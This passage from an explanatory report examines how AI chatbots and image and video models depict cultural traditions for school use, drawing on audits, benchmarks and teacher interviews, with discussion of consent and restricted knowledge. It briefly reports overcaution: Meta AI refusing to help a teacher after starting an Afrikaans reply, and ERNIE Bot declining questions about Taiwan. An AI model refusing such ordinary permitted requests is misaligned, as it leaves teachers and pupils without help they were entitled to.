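None of these studies repeated the ten-country test on the image models of 2026, so progress since then hasn't been measured directly. If DALL-E 3 and Nano Banana Pro are typical of their generations, traditional dress in everyday scenes has become somewhat rarer. Rewritten prompts still contained clichés in spring 2026. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found that, with English prompts, Nano Banana 2's score for social stereotypes was 27.5 percentage points higher for comics than for photographs. Teachers who want a folk tale as a comic strip may therefore get more clichés than tests on single photographs suggest, although this study didn't measure how heritage was depicted.

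More recently, *CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models on 1,000 prompts written for 12 countries. Three people from each country rated a sample of the clips. The table gives their scores, from 0 to 1, for the three commercial models and the best free one.

| Model | Cultural elements | Actions in the prompt | Visible writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
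| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Han and colleagues conclude that models follow prompts well but miss cultural detail. The viewers' scores only partly support this, since each model scored about as well on cultural elements as on actions. Written text in the clips scored much lower. In a clip of *shogi*, a Japanese board game, HappyHorse got the scene right but put the wrong characters on the pieces, and a free model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, showed something like chess.

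The models depicted clothing, food and buildings better than greetings, performances and rituals. A costume only has to look right, while a ritual also needs the right movements in the right order. Several models were noticeably worse at depicting the cultures of Ethiopia, Malaysia and Nigeria than that of the United States.

Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CultureScore*, reported worse results using the ten-country prompts. An AI judge answered questions about each clip, and the best of three models, Wan 2.2, scored 56.8 percent. The judge ranked Veo 3.1 Fast last, with 51.0 percent, but 45 viewers from nine of the countries ranked it first. The researchers tested Veo on only a tenth of the material because of the cost, which may explain some of the disagreement. On gestures alone, the judge also ranked Veo first, but with only 52.1 percent.

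Outsiders are also least likely to notice mistakes in gestures. One of Han and colleagues' prompts asked for Ethiopians crossing themselves, which they do with the fingers pinched together. None of the models shown for that prompt got the gesture right, so a pupil who copied one of their clips would learn it incorrectly.

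## School material: what audits and teachers find, and what learners take from it

A mistake in a generated clip or story reaches a class only if pupils or teachers use AI for schoolwork, and many now do. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, from the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, reports that 46 percent of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same results, reports that about one student in five uses AI for schoolwork almost every day.

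Brazil is close to this average, at 48 percent, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Pesquisa* (2026), an article from a Russian state news outlet. For its national survey, *TIC Educação 2024*, Cetic.br interviewed 7,476 pupils and 1,462 teachers between August 2024 and March 2025. Thirty-seven percent of pupils, and 70 percent of those in upper secondary school, used generative AI to research schoolwork, and 43 percent of teachers used it to prepare material. Only 19 percent of the pupils who used generative AI said a teacher had shown them how to use it for learning.

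The next edition, Cetic.br's *TIC Educação 2025* (2026), covered only school managers, so it has no newer figures for pupils. The share of managers who had discussed rules for AI in meetings with staff or families rose from 40 to 60 percent in a year, which suggests that schools are paying more attention.

All these surveys cover schoolwork in general. A pupil who asks for help with fractions counts the same as one who asks about a festival, so the figures don't show how much generated material about traditions reaches classrooms.

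### Brazil's law on Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous culture

Brazil is a good place to test such material because its law specifies cultural content that schools must teach. Law 10.639 of 2003 made Afro-Brazilian history and culture compulsory, and Law 11.645 of 2008 added the history and culture of Indigenous peoples. The rule, now Article 26-A of the national education law, applies to public and private primary and secondary schools.

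The article requires schools to cover the history of Africa and Africans, the struggles of Black and Indigenous people in Brazil, their cultures, and their contributions to the country's society, economy and politics. Schools must include this content in every subject, including maths, but especially in art, literature and Brazilian history.

Article 26-A places the duty on schools, not on the companies whose chatbots teachers use. Instituto Alana, a Brazilian children's rights organisation, wants the two laws to cover AI systems in schools too. Its *O algoritmo que discrimina*, a short summary of research done for the institute, argues that tools which erase or distort this content work against the laws.

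In *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem e a Educação das Relações Étnico-Raciais*, Silva (2025) audited the free versions of seven AI services in September and October 2025 by giving them planned requests and recording their failures. Five were foreign: ChatGPT (GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Meta AI (Llama 4) and DeepSeek R1. Maritaca AI (Sabiá-3) and Amazônia IA were Brazilian.

Silva opened new accounts for the audit and hid his location, so that earlier searches would not influence the answers. He put each prompt to each service five times, which gave 35 answers per prompt. Most prompts were requests a teacher might make when preparing a lesson.

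### One musician from every state

The first test asked for a list of musical artists for a secondary school activity, one from each Brazilian state, with up to 50 words about each. A second prompt asked for Black artists and a third for Indigenous ones. Silva checked where the artists came from, what kind of art they made and whether their names were right.

Amazônia IA placed Banda Eva, a group from Bahia, in the southern state of Santa Catarina, and added that it came from Curitiba, the capital of a different state. DeepSeek placed Cidadão Instigado, a rock band from Ceará in the north-east, in Amazonas and wrongly called its music instrumental. In a list of Indigenous musicians, Meta AI included Daiara Tukano but described her as a visual artist and teacher.

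Silva judged the services leniently. He accepted Caetano Veloso, who is from Bahia, as an artist from Rio de Janeiro because Veloso has lived there. He also accepted an Indigenous artist for any state where that artist's people live.

The published error rates for this test differ slightly between documents, and one of them doesn't fit the number of answers.

| Artists requested | Published share of answers with an error | Nearest count out of 35 |
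|---|---|---|
| Any | 77.1% | 27 (77.1%) |
| Black | 87.5% | 30 (85.7%) or 31 (88.6%) |
| Indigenous | 98% in Silva's summary, 100% in Alana's | 34 (97.1%) |

Silva writes in his results that only one answer for Indigenous artists had no explicit error, so the best figure for answers with explicit errors is 34 out of 35. The 87.5 percent for Black artists would fit 28 answers out of 32, but Silva doesn't mention leaving any answers out.

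These percentages count whole answers. Each answer could contain 27 artists, one for each of the 26 states and the Federal District, and a single mistake made the whole answer count as wrong. The percentages therefore give little indication of how many artists were wrong. The figure of 88 percent for Indian stories was counted in a similar way, since it includes every story in which annotators marked at least one passage.

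Silva's regional results allow a rough minimum. For the general prompt, 37 percent of the answers had an error in the Southeast, the region of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, and over 50 percent had one in each of the other four regions. An average answer therefore had errors in at least

0.37 + 4 × 0.50 ≈ 2.4 regions.

Each of those regions must contain at least one wrong or missing entry, which makes at least 2.4 of the 27 entries, or 9 percent. The same calculation gives at least 12 percent for Black artists and 13 percent for Indigenous artists. The true shares could be much higher, because several mistakes in one region count only once. Even at the minimum of two or three errors, a teacher would have to check all 27 names to find them.

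Silva concludes that the services did worse on Black and Indigenous artists. The evidence for Indigenous artists is fairly good. If all the answers were independent, a difference as large as 27 against 34 would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The overall difference for Black artists is only three or four answers, which could easily be due to chance. The regional results are stronger, since the error rate for Black artists was at least 66 percent in every region, including the Southeast, where the rate for artists in general was 37 percent.

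The three requests also differ in difficulty. A person who knows Brazilian music well could probably name a musician from every state, but might struggle to name an Indigenous one from each. Silva didn't give teachers the prompts or compare the answers with textbooks, so the audit can't show whether a teacher without AI would have done better. The difference in results still matters in the classroom because the law requires schools to teach the content that the services handled worst.

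### Answers that no artist could be found

Sometimes the services gave no name. Meta AI wrote that it had found no specific Indigenous artist from Amapá or Bahia. Maritaca AI declined to make the list because no information was available for every state, and added that Indigenous representation in music is limited. Amazônia IA replied that not every state has recognised Indigenous artists.

Silva counted a region as missing when an answer named no artist for more than half of the region's states. This never happened with the general prompt. The table shows how often it happened with the other two prompts, as a share of the 35 answers.

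| Region | Black artists | Indigenous artists |
|---|---|---|
| North | 23% | 29% |
| Northeast | 3% | 26% |
| Centre-West | 20% | 20% |
| Southeast | 3% | 23% |
| South | 34% | 29% |

The figure for Black artists is highest in the South, where white people make up a larger share of the population than in any other region. A pupil there might conclude from the answer that the region's music owes nothing to Black musicians. For Indigenous artists, the North has one of the two highest figures. It contains most of the Brazilian Amazon and has the largest Indigenous population of the five regions.

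Silva treats all these replies as errors, but some are worse than others. Meta AI's reply only describes a failed search. Amazônia IA's reply suggests that the artists don't exist or don't deserve recognition, and Maritaca AI's remark presents a gap in its own answer as a fact about Indigenous music. A class that got Meta AI's reply could still ask a local musician, but the other two replies suggest that there is nobody to ask.

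### Professionals and mathematical objects

In the second test, each service drafted a four-step lesson on careers that used one Brazilian professional as an example. Across the 35 answers, Silva counted 23 different people for the general prompt, 20 when he asked for a Black professional and 8 when he asked for an Indigenous one. ChatGPT and Gemini both suggested Sônia Guajajara, the minister for Indigenous peoples.

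She is a real and suitable example, so the fault is repetition. With eight names, two answers drawn at random would name the same person at least one time in eight, compared with at least one time in 23 for the general prompt. Pupils who met the same minister every year might come to think of her as the exception. But the difference between 23 and 20 is too small to show that the services can name fewer Black professionals.

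Two services also mentioned historical figures, such as the abolitionist Luiz Gama and Zumbi dos Palmares, who led a community of people who had escaped slavery. Silva suggests that the services may lack information about Black people today. Alana's summary goes further, stating that every Black person those two services gave as an example was a dead historical figure.

The wording of the prompts offers a simpler explanation. Only the prompts for Black and Indigenous professionals included a request to consider these groups' contributions to Brazilian history. The answers Silva quotes mention Zumbi and Gama in response to that request. A fairer comparison would have added the same request about history to the general prompt.

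In the third test, on maths, Silva asked for five interesting objects, instruments or buildings connected with numbers, suitable for a sixth-year class in Brazil. The services often chose the abacus, the tangram (a Chinese puzzle), the Fibonacci spiral and the balance scale. They also chose the Parthenon and Rubik's cube. None of the 35 answers included anything connected with Indigenous peoples.

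Silva and Alana both write in their summaries that the answers included no African objects either. But some answers in Silva's results did include the Egyptian pyramids, though without mentioning that Egypt is in Africa, so a class would probably not have learned anything about African mathematics from them.

Zero out of 35 doesn't mean that the services never mention Indigenous objects. If they do so in a share *r* of their answers, the chance of seeing none in 35 independent answers is (1 − *r*)³⁵. This chance falls to 5 percent when

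*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.08.

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent. But five answers from the same service are not independent, because the same model with the same habits wrote them all. A standard correction replaces 35 with a smaller effective number:

effective number = 35 ÷ (1 + 4*ρ),

where *ρ* measures how alike answers from one service are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The 4 is the number of other answers from the same service. Silva's figures don't give *ρ*, so the table uses three possible values.

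| *ρ* | Effective number of answers | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 23% |
| 1 | 7 | 35% |

Most teachers use only one or two services, and the evidence for any single service is weaker still. A service that chose no Indigenous objects in five answers could still choose them up to 45 percent of the time. The test is good evidence that these services rarely chose Indigenous objects unless asked, but it can't rank the services or give a precise rate for any of them.

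Silva then asked for objects linked to African or Afro-Brazilian culture and, separately, to Indigenous culture. The services now produced examples, but some were false or unsuitable. Amazônia IA described a traditional Afro-Brazilian straw toy called "Abacaxi de Palhaço" (clown's pineapple), which doesn't exist. Maritaca AI suggested a lesson on weights used to weigh gold and enslaved people. Meta AI recommended "African masks" without naming a people or country, a clear case of flattening.

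One of Silva's criticisms is debatable. He objects to Grok's choice of the *quipu*, the knotted cords the Incas used to record numbers, because it comes from outside Brazil. His prompt asked for Indigenous culture and mentioned Brazil only to describe the school, so the answer met the request. But the *quipu* would be a poor choice for a teacher trying to cover the Indigenous peoples of Brazil.

ChatGPT also offered to draw the Ishango bone, a notched prehistoric bone from central Africa. The picture was heavily simplified. A photograph of the real bone, now in a museum in Brussels, would have served the class better and taken no longer to find.

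### Web searches and missing warnings

Some of the services searched the web before answering, particularly when the prompt mentioned Black or Indigenous people. These answers could take more than ten times as long as the others. Only these answers linked to sources, but the links became shorter or disappeared when Silva exported the text. A teacher who pasted such an answer into a worksheet might therefore lose the links that made it easy to check.

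Silva didn't compare error rates with and without a search, so the audit can't show how much searching helped. He found no warning that the answers might be unsuitable for school, and some services encouraged pupils to use them for schoolwork, including one that offered a pupil a list "ready to hand in".

The results also no longer describe current products, because several of the developers had released new versions by the time Silva published. He made the prompts public, so other researchers could repeat the audit, ideally with more answers per service and a second person to check the coding.

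### The work of adapting AI to a local class

An audit shows what a service produces when nobody corrects it. Teachers can improve the material by rewording the prompt or editing the result, so the harm to a class also depends on how much of this work they do. In *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 teachers about this work, ten each from South Africa, Taiwan and the United States, all of whom used AI often.

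The researchers use the term "cultural distance" for the gap between what an AI system produces by default and what a particular class needs. They judged it by the effort teachers described and whether the result was usable. The table shows how many teachers described each situation, and most described more than one.

| Teachers' task or problem | Effort and result | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to parents and pupils | Small edits, usable | 10 |
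| Engaging classroom activities | Small edits, usable | 20 |
| Test questions at the right level | Repeated prompts or rewriting, usable | 10 |
| Activities based on local culture | Repeated prompts or added knowledge, usable | 6 |
| Local languages and traditions | Several attempts, not usable | 8 |
| Topics or tools blocked by rules | Not usable | 2 |

A kindergarten teacher in Taiwan found AI excellent for advice on making slides more colourful for pupils with learning disabilities, but useless for explaining a local dish. She asked ChatGPT about two versions of an Indigenous dish of raw meat marinated with millet. They have different names, and the version from her village needs less time to marinate. ChatGPT could not explain the difference. When the researchers searched for the two names, they found almost nothing, so a better prompt would probably not have helped.

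Because she is not a member of the community, she usually asks village elders about such things, and she hoped that more accurate AI would save her some of these visits. But the visits were also how she could tell that ChatGPT's answer was inadequate, so a teacher who stopped making them would lose that check.

In South Africa, most of the failures involved language. A teacher of Sepedi, one of the country's official languages, wanted ChatGPT to explain ideas in his pupils' home language. The answers made little sense and were sometimes in Sesotho, a related language. Another teacher watched Meta AI start a reply in Afrikaans, delete it and refuse to help. Both teachers went back to English. Their pupils lost an explanation in their own language, which is an allocational harm rather than a false account of their culture.

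Of the eight teachers in the "local languages and traditions" row, seven were South African and one was the Taiwanese kindergarten teacher. The South African examples concern language. The study therefore gives good examples of weak language support, but its detailed evidence that AI can't describe a tradition at all comes largely from one teacher and one pair of dishes.

Two other teachers faced restrictions that a better prompt could not have overcome. ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, declined some questions about Taiwan from a primary school teacher there, and a teacher in Texas could not use AI because his school had banned it. Only the first case is a failure of the software.

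### Usable and accurate

Material that a teacher finds usable can still be wrong. One South African teacher found AI vague about local culture, so she added her own material to a lesson on Shakespeare. She told pupils that in many South African cultures a wife can't divorce, that some women may poison their husbands instead, and that Zulu couples can't easily end a marriage. The comparison made the play feel closer to her class, and Xiao and colleagues count it as a successful adaptation.

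Other people who know Zulu marriage customs might call it an oversimplification, or worse. The researchers didn't ask any, because they were studying effort, not accuracy. The example shows why a teacher's check doesn't establish that material is accurate. A teacher may belong to a different community from the one in the lesson, or repeat a cliché about their own.

The study does not measure time either. It cites a Gallup survey in which 60 percent of American teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, with average savings of 5.9 hours a week. A teacher who has to rewrite every reference to local life may save much less, but neither the survey nor the interviews show how much. If the difference is large, teachers whose pupils' cultures are poorly documented will benefit least from AI.

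The interviews probably understate how often teachers give up. All 30 were frequent users with an interest in culture, and Xiao and colleagues point out that less persistent teachers would have stopped sooner. The table counts the teachers who described each problem. These counts aren't failure rates, because a teacher who never asked about a local tradition had no chance to see AI get it wrong.

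Some teachers correct the material and also teach their pupils about these problems. For *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the same team interviewed 30 teachers who give lessons about AI in the same three places. These teachers described trying to prevent the loss of local languages, among other inequalities, and wanted companies to adapt their tools to local cultures.

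### Effects on pupils

Silva collected the answers from accounts he had set up himself, and no child read them. Alana describes the errors as a concrete obstacle for children at a time when they should have access to examples that affirm their identity and history. This may well be true, but the audit measured only the errors and did not test how they affect children.

A faulty answer affects a pupil only if the teacher misses the fault or the pupil uses the chatbot alone, and the pupil then reads the passage, believes it and remembers it. Any of these steps can fail. Children forget much of what is on worksheets, and a pupil from a musical Black family in southern Brazil would know at once that "no artist found" was wrong.

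Nearly half of 15-year-olds use chatbots to learn at least weekly, so a teacher often has no chance to correct the answer. Few of the Brazilian pupils who use AI had received guidance from a teacher. PISA also found that "hasty reading", in which students read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 percent, although the survey doesn't connect the increase to AI. A pupil who reads like this is unlikely to notice that a band is in the wrong state.

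PISA also compared AI use with science scores. In most countries, students who didn't use chatbots for specific schoolwork tasks scored higher than those who did. Students who used AI weekly to help them learn scored about the same as non-users. Students who used it frequently and had learned at school to judge the quality of its answers scored slightly higher than those who rarely or never used it.

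These are associations, and the cause could run in either direction. Struggling pupils may turn to chatbots more often, and better schools may be more likely to teach pupils how to judge the answers. The OECD found that students from better-off families reported such teaching more often. The scores don't measure what students believe about a culture, but if pupils need training to catch a false account of a tradition, those from poorer families are less likely to get it.

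The clearest measured effect of AI on cultural expression still comes from the Indian experiment that Rettberg and Wigers cite, in which participants' writing became more Western. The experiment doesn't show that the participants thought differently about India, or that a pupil who reads a generated story will change in the same way.

The following table separates what researchers have measured from the effects on pupils that people infer.

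| Feared effect on pupils | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|
| They learn false details about a tradition | False details in generated text and pictures |
| They believe that a group has no artists or inventors | Missing examples and "none found" answers |
| They come to see a group through clichés | Repeated names, clothes and plots |
| They write less like people in their own community | More Western writing by Indian participants using AI suggestions |
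| They think less of their own group, or of themselves | Concerns of teachers and campaigners |

The first fear needs the least additional evidence, because schools give pupils texts to learn from and there is no obvious reason why a false sentence about a festival should be harder to learn than a true one. The last fear needs the most, because a child's view of their own group also depends on family, friends, neighbours and television, and a few poor worksheets may have little effect. But pupils in Brazil may meet the same omissions in textbooks and in AI answers, and the two could reinforce each other.

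Older school material gives a hint of what long exposure might do. Jeffery remarks that many American students are surprised to learn that Native peoples still exist, which fits a curriculum that rarely mentions them after 1900. But Jeffery is drawing on encounters with such students and doesn't compare them with students who had better lessons. Films or a lack of Native neighbours could also have led them to think that Native peoples no longer exist.

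An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give one group of classes a generated lesson about a tradition, a second group the same lesson corrected by tradition bearers, and a third group a lesson on something else. They would then test what pupils knew and believed straight afterwards and again some months later. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the errors. Comparing the first and third would show whether a faulty lesson is better than none, which matters to teachers who would otherwise leave the tradition out.

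Such a study would have to be fairly large, because pupils in one class influence each other, just as answers from one service resemble each other. Suppose 600 pupils take part in 24 classes of 25, and the similarity within a class is *ρ* = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration. The correction used for the audit then gives

600 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 176.

The 600 pupils would provide about as much information as 176 pupils sampled independently, divided among three groups. Researchers would also need to analyse pupils from the community in the lesson separately, because an average over the whole class could hide the effects on each group. A Kaingang child in southern Brazil who reads that her state has no Indigenous musicians may know better and feel insulted, while a classmate with no Indigenous relatives may simply believe it.

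## Respect, consent and disputed traditions

People may object to a lesson about their traditions even if every detail is correct. Many Navajo families tell stories about the trickster Coyote only in winter. If a chatbot accurately retells one for a worksheet in May, a Navajo pupil who takes the worksheet home may have to explain to a grandparent why the school ignored the rule.

### Faults that accuracy does not fix

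The Coyote stories are a mild case of restricted knowledge, since the rule only limits the time of year when they can be told. Stricter rules may limit a ceremony to initiated members or a song to one family. Language models are likely to break such rules, because a training text can contain a story without the conditions for telling it. For example, an old anthropological report might describe a ceremony in full without mentioning who was allowed to watch.

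Most of the tests described so far would miss this fault, and some would penalise a model for avoiding it. Silva, for example, counted "no artist found" as an error. That made sense for his prompts, but a test of restricted knowledge would need the opposite rule. A good answer about a secret ceremony would explain that the community keeps it private, then tell pupils what the community does share.

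Using sacred designs as decoration can also cause offence. In 1994, the Federal Court of Australia ruled in favour of Aboriginal artists whose work a company had copied onto carpets. Some of the designs showed sacred subjects, and buyers would have walked on them. Copying the designs more exactly would not have made the carpets less offensive. A teacher can now use an image generator to make an "Aboriginal-style" border for a worksheet in seconds. The law would probably help less here, because the artists won by showing that the carpets copied particular works, while a generated border may imitate a style without copying any one picture.

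The past tense can make a living practice seem extinct. "Huayao women stitched black-and-white patterns on their skirts" is true, but a pupil who reads it will probably conclude that they have stopped. Clothes in pictures can have the same effect. According to an opinion piece published by the United Nations (2026), an AI system asked for an image of Indigenous people will probably show feathered headpieces and beadwork, as in a travel brochure. Many of the people who own such clothes wear jeans on most days.

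The last fault is use without consent or credit. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) recounts that researchers, governments and churches long collected information about Indigenous peoples without their consent. Much of it later reached print and then the web, where programs that gather training data can copy it. The columnist Niigaan Sinclair calls AI "basically theft" for a similar reason in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity* (2026). His charge applies equally to novels and traditional stories, but a novelist can at least sell or refuse the rights. A traditional story may have been published under the name of a collector who had no right to give it away.

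### What people in 13 countries want kept out of AI

Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues surveyed 5,629 adults online between September 2024 and January 2025 to find out what people more generally want from generative AI (*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, 2026). The researchers all work for Google, which develops generative AI. Each country had at least 300 respondents except Cameroon, which had 56.

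Survey respondents described what culture means to them and which practices and objects matter most. They named foods such as *feijoada* in Brazil and *harees* in the United Arab Emirates, and festivals such as New Yam in Nigeria and the Day of the Dead in Mexico. They also chose the three most important parts of their cultural identity from a list of 19. "Religion or tradition" came first with 48 percent, followed by family (39), nationality (36) and ethnicity or tribe (34). The paper reports that religion or tradition was in the top three everywhere, but in its figures for South Korea it ranked behind family, ethnicity and home area. The category is also very broad, since a person who never prays might choose it because of a harvest festival.

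Another question was whether any aspects of respondents' cultures should "NEVER be represented in generative AI tools". Those who said yes could explain in their own words.

| Country | Yes | No | Not sure | One of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 28% | 40% | 32% | Samba or Carnival shown commercially and out of context |
| Cameroon | 43% | 34% | 23% | Language, ancestral libations |
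| France | 29% | 37% | 34% | The church, religion |
| Germany | 33% | 37% | 30% | Any people at all, because of fake images |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% | Stereotypes of the country |
| Indonesia | 35% | 43% | 22% | Massacres |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% | One's own identity |
| Japan | 35% | 30% | 35% | Relationships involving specific people |
| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% | Traditions and language |
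| Nigeria | 34% | 45% | 22% | Prayers |
| South Korea | 28% | 43% | 29% | Damage to human dignity |
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | 33% | 25% | Pyramids and Egyptian monuments |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% | Spiritual and historical matters |

The table shows that about 34 percent of all respondents said some things should stay out of AI, while 38 percent said no. Yes was ahead in only four countries. These results don't support the "significant global consensus" that Van Liemt and colleagues see. A minority view can still deserve protection, because a community's rule about a ceremony binds its members even if most people in their country have never heard of it. But a survey of a few hundred people per country will rarely reach anyone entitled to explain such a rule.

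The written answers also include very different objections. The Nigerian who wrote "prayers" apparently wanted them kept out of AI altogether, while the Brazilian objected to how AI might show samba. Other answers concerned painful history, such as slavery in the United States. A chatbot that refused all these subjects would be of little use in a history lesson. The Brazilian also named the struggles of Indigenous and Afro-Brazilian peoples, which Brazilian law requires schools to teach.

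Van Liemt and colleagues propose handling this in two tiers. AI systems would not generate sacred rituals, particular prayers or images of the divine that people have said should never appear. They would generate other religious material only if they could ensure high accuracy, perhaps by retrieving documents from authoritative sources. The distinction is useful, but someone has to decide what belongs in the first tier. The paper's examples include "monuments" in the Emirates, and a system that applied the same rule elsewhere might refuse to show a class the pyramids.

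Another suggestion is to make a model more or less likely to refuse depending on the user's location. This would work badly for restricted knowledge, because the rules about sharing it depend on the ceremony, wherever the person asking is. For example, a pupil in Munich who asked about a Nigerian rite would get the refusal settings for Germany.

Van Liemt and colleagues call their survey sample nationally representative, but their age table shows no Nigerian respondent over 34 and puts 55 percent of the Americans between 18 and 24. Either few older people took part in those countries or the table covers only some of the respondents. In both cases, the survey can't show what elders think, and in many communities elders decide what others may tell.

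Respondents also chose whether an AI that is unsure how to depict something should add a disclaimer, offer several versions or decline. The paper doesn't report how many chose each option, but it concludes that people considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result.

### Protocols, principles and labels

Some communities have already written down their conditions for the use of their traditions. In Australia, Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) means the heritage of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, including stories, designs, languages and ceremonies. ICIP protocols call for writers, film-makers and museums to get consent from the right people, credit them, share the benefits and keep secret material secret. In *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World*, written for the Australian Society of Authors, Gul (2026) describes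 considering the protocols as an important part of the writing process. This step would still be needed if a chatbot wrote the first draft.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) apply to data about Indigenous peoples. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019, partly in response to rules that encourage scientists to make data as easy as possible to find and reuse. An archive that followed CARE would consult a community before releasing recordings for AI training, even if the archive owned the tapes. The Alliance has since called for Indigenous leadership, transparency and impact assessment in AI, according to the University of Waikato's *Indigenous AI*.

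Communities can use labels to attach conditions to a single item. Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous control of data, provides Traditional Knowledge Labels that a community can add to a catalogue record or web page. A label can indicate that only women should see a photograph, that a story is meant for one season, or that users must credit the community.

| Rule | What it can require when people use AI | What it cannot do |
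|---|---|---|
| ICIP protocols | A publisher or funder can make consent and credit a condition of a contract | Bind a developer who has signed no such contract |
| CARE principles | An archive that adopts them can refuse to supply recordings for training, or set the community's terms | Make other archives adopt them, or recover copies already taken |
| Labels | Developers can build a retrieval system that reads each label and follows it | Stop a program from copying a picture without its label |

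All three rules are easier to follow with retrieval than with training. If a model trains on a labelled photograph, the label is at most a few words among billions, and the model may not connect it with a similar picture it generates later. A retrieval system fetches the catalogue record, so the label is available while the system writes. Consent is also easier to withdraw with retrieval, because a museum can remove a recording from a searchable collection on the day a family asks, while a developer can't easily remove the recording's influence from a trained model.

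A community can also set its conditions before anyone trains a model. National Indigenous Times' *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo, a seven-year project with funding from New Zealand's government. It aims to enable small Indigenous language communities to build their own speech recognition and other AI tools while keeping control of their data. The project starts with Māori, and its methods could also support Hawaiian and Samoan. Because it concerns language tools, it can't show whether such control produces better accounts of rituals or crafts.

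### UNESCO on AI and living heritage

UNESCO has also supported community control of data, but mostly through recommendations and training. Its 2025 *Global Report on Cultural Policies* warned that AI systems "pose new risks to cultural diversity" (quoted in APC and Derechos Digitales, 2025). In September 2025, an independent group of experts launched a report for UNESCO at its world conference on cultural policy. The report's recommendations are meant to make AI support cultural diversity and human creativity, according to *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture* by NEMO, a network of European museum organisations. For the same conference, the ICH NGO Forum (2025), which represents organisations working on living heritage, asked that communities "always remain at the centre" of safeguarding.

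In September 2026, Greece's culture ministry held a conference on AI and living heritage in cooperation with UNESCO. Its programme, *Generative Traditions* (Hellenic Ministry of Culture, 2026), contrasts AI, which works by processing data, with living heritage, which survives through practice, participation, memory and transmission between generations. By this account, even perfect instructions for making a Huayao skirt would leave something out, because a pupil who followed them would not have learned from a maker.

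Later that month, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group, brought Indigenous leaders together with technologists and funders in New York. UNESCO published the conclusions on 21 October. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), they centre on data commons, shared arrangements that let a community set the terms for access to its linguistic and cultural data. Indigenous peoples would take part in decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design. A six-month programme of online training and mentoring will help five or six Indigenous-led projects set up such arrangements.

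This is a small start, and it does not bind developers. AIthropology Lab also points out that communities have less money, technical capacity and bargaining power than the companies they deal with, and that one such company helped to convene the meeting. Data commons can only cover what a community still controls, so pictures and texts that developers have already copied from the web would remain in their collections.

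### Traditions without one owner or one version

Asking for consent is harder when people disagree about whose tradition it is or what it consists of, as they do with lavash, a thin flatbread. UNESCO added lavash to its heritage list for Armenia in 2014, and two years later added a joint entry for flatbread making from Azerbaijan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey, which also names lavash. A worksheet that calls lavash "an Armenian bread" is accurate, but an Azerbaijani family may feel that it takes sides. Neither listing gives anyone exclusive ownership, so a lesson can mention both and explain that people disagree about whose tradition lavash is.

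Sometimes people within one country disagree about a tradition. In the Netherlands, Saint Nicholas traditionally arrives in November with helpers called Black Petes, whom white people have played in dark make-up. Many Dutch people grew up seeing this as a harmless children's festival, while others, including many Black Dutch people, find it racist. Many towns have replaced the make-up with smudges of soot. An image generator asked to draw the festival has to show one kind of helper or the other. Either picture can be accurate for some town in some year, but pupils can't learn about the dispute from either one, so the teacher has to explain it.

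A tradition can also be newer than it looks. The Day of the Dead is old, but Mexico City's big parade for it began in 2016, after a James Bond film showed an invented one. A text that calls the parade ancient is wrong, but so is one that calls it fake, because people in the city now hold it every year. The simplest solution is for the text to say when the parade began.

### Who should decide

One answer to these disputes is to let communities decide how others portray them. UNU's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026) summarises the United Nations opinion piece by Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park as calling for Indigenous peoples to have "meaningful authority" over how AI systems that draw on their languages, knowledge or cultural materials are developed and used. Community members may be the only people who know that a story should be told only in winter. They also live with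 the effects of a bad account, while the publisher or developer usually doesn't. Outsiders have so often taken material without asking that a promise to be careful is a weak safeguard.

Others argue that such authority can also do harm. In *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003), the anthropologist Michael Brown warned that treating culture as a group's property could restrict the exchange of ideas that cultures and scholarship depend on. Approving one version of a practice may also discourage people from changing it. If every chatbot retrieved the same official account of a festival, students might think that a village that had changed its procession was doing it wrong.

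A related problem is that official spokespeople may not represent everyone who practises a tradition. Governments submit the nominations for UNESCO's lists, along with evidence of community consent (Time Machine, *UNESCO Intangible Cultural Heritage*). China's culinary traditions were among the candidates when the committee met in Xiamen on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO official hails China as exemplar in safeguarding intangible cultural heritage* (2026). It would be hard for any one spokesperson to represent cooks in both Sichuan and Anhui.

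Letting a community decide how lessons describe its customs is difficult when its members disagree. One example is *chhaupadi*, a custom in parts of western Nepal of making women sleep in a hut while they menstruate. Nepali women have campaigned against it, and Nepal made it a crime in 2017. If village leaders controlled the lessons, they could present the custom as a matter of purity or leave it out. The women who refuse to use the huts also belong to the village, so any rule that the community decides must specify who counts as the community. People often accuse such critics of merely adopting foreign ideas, a charge the philosopher Uma Narayan rejected in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997).

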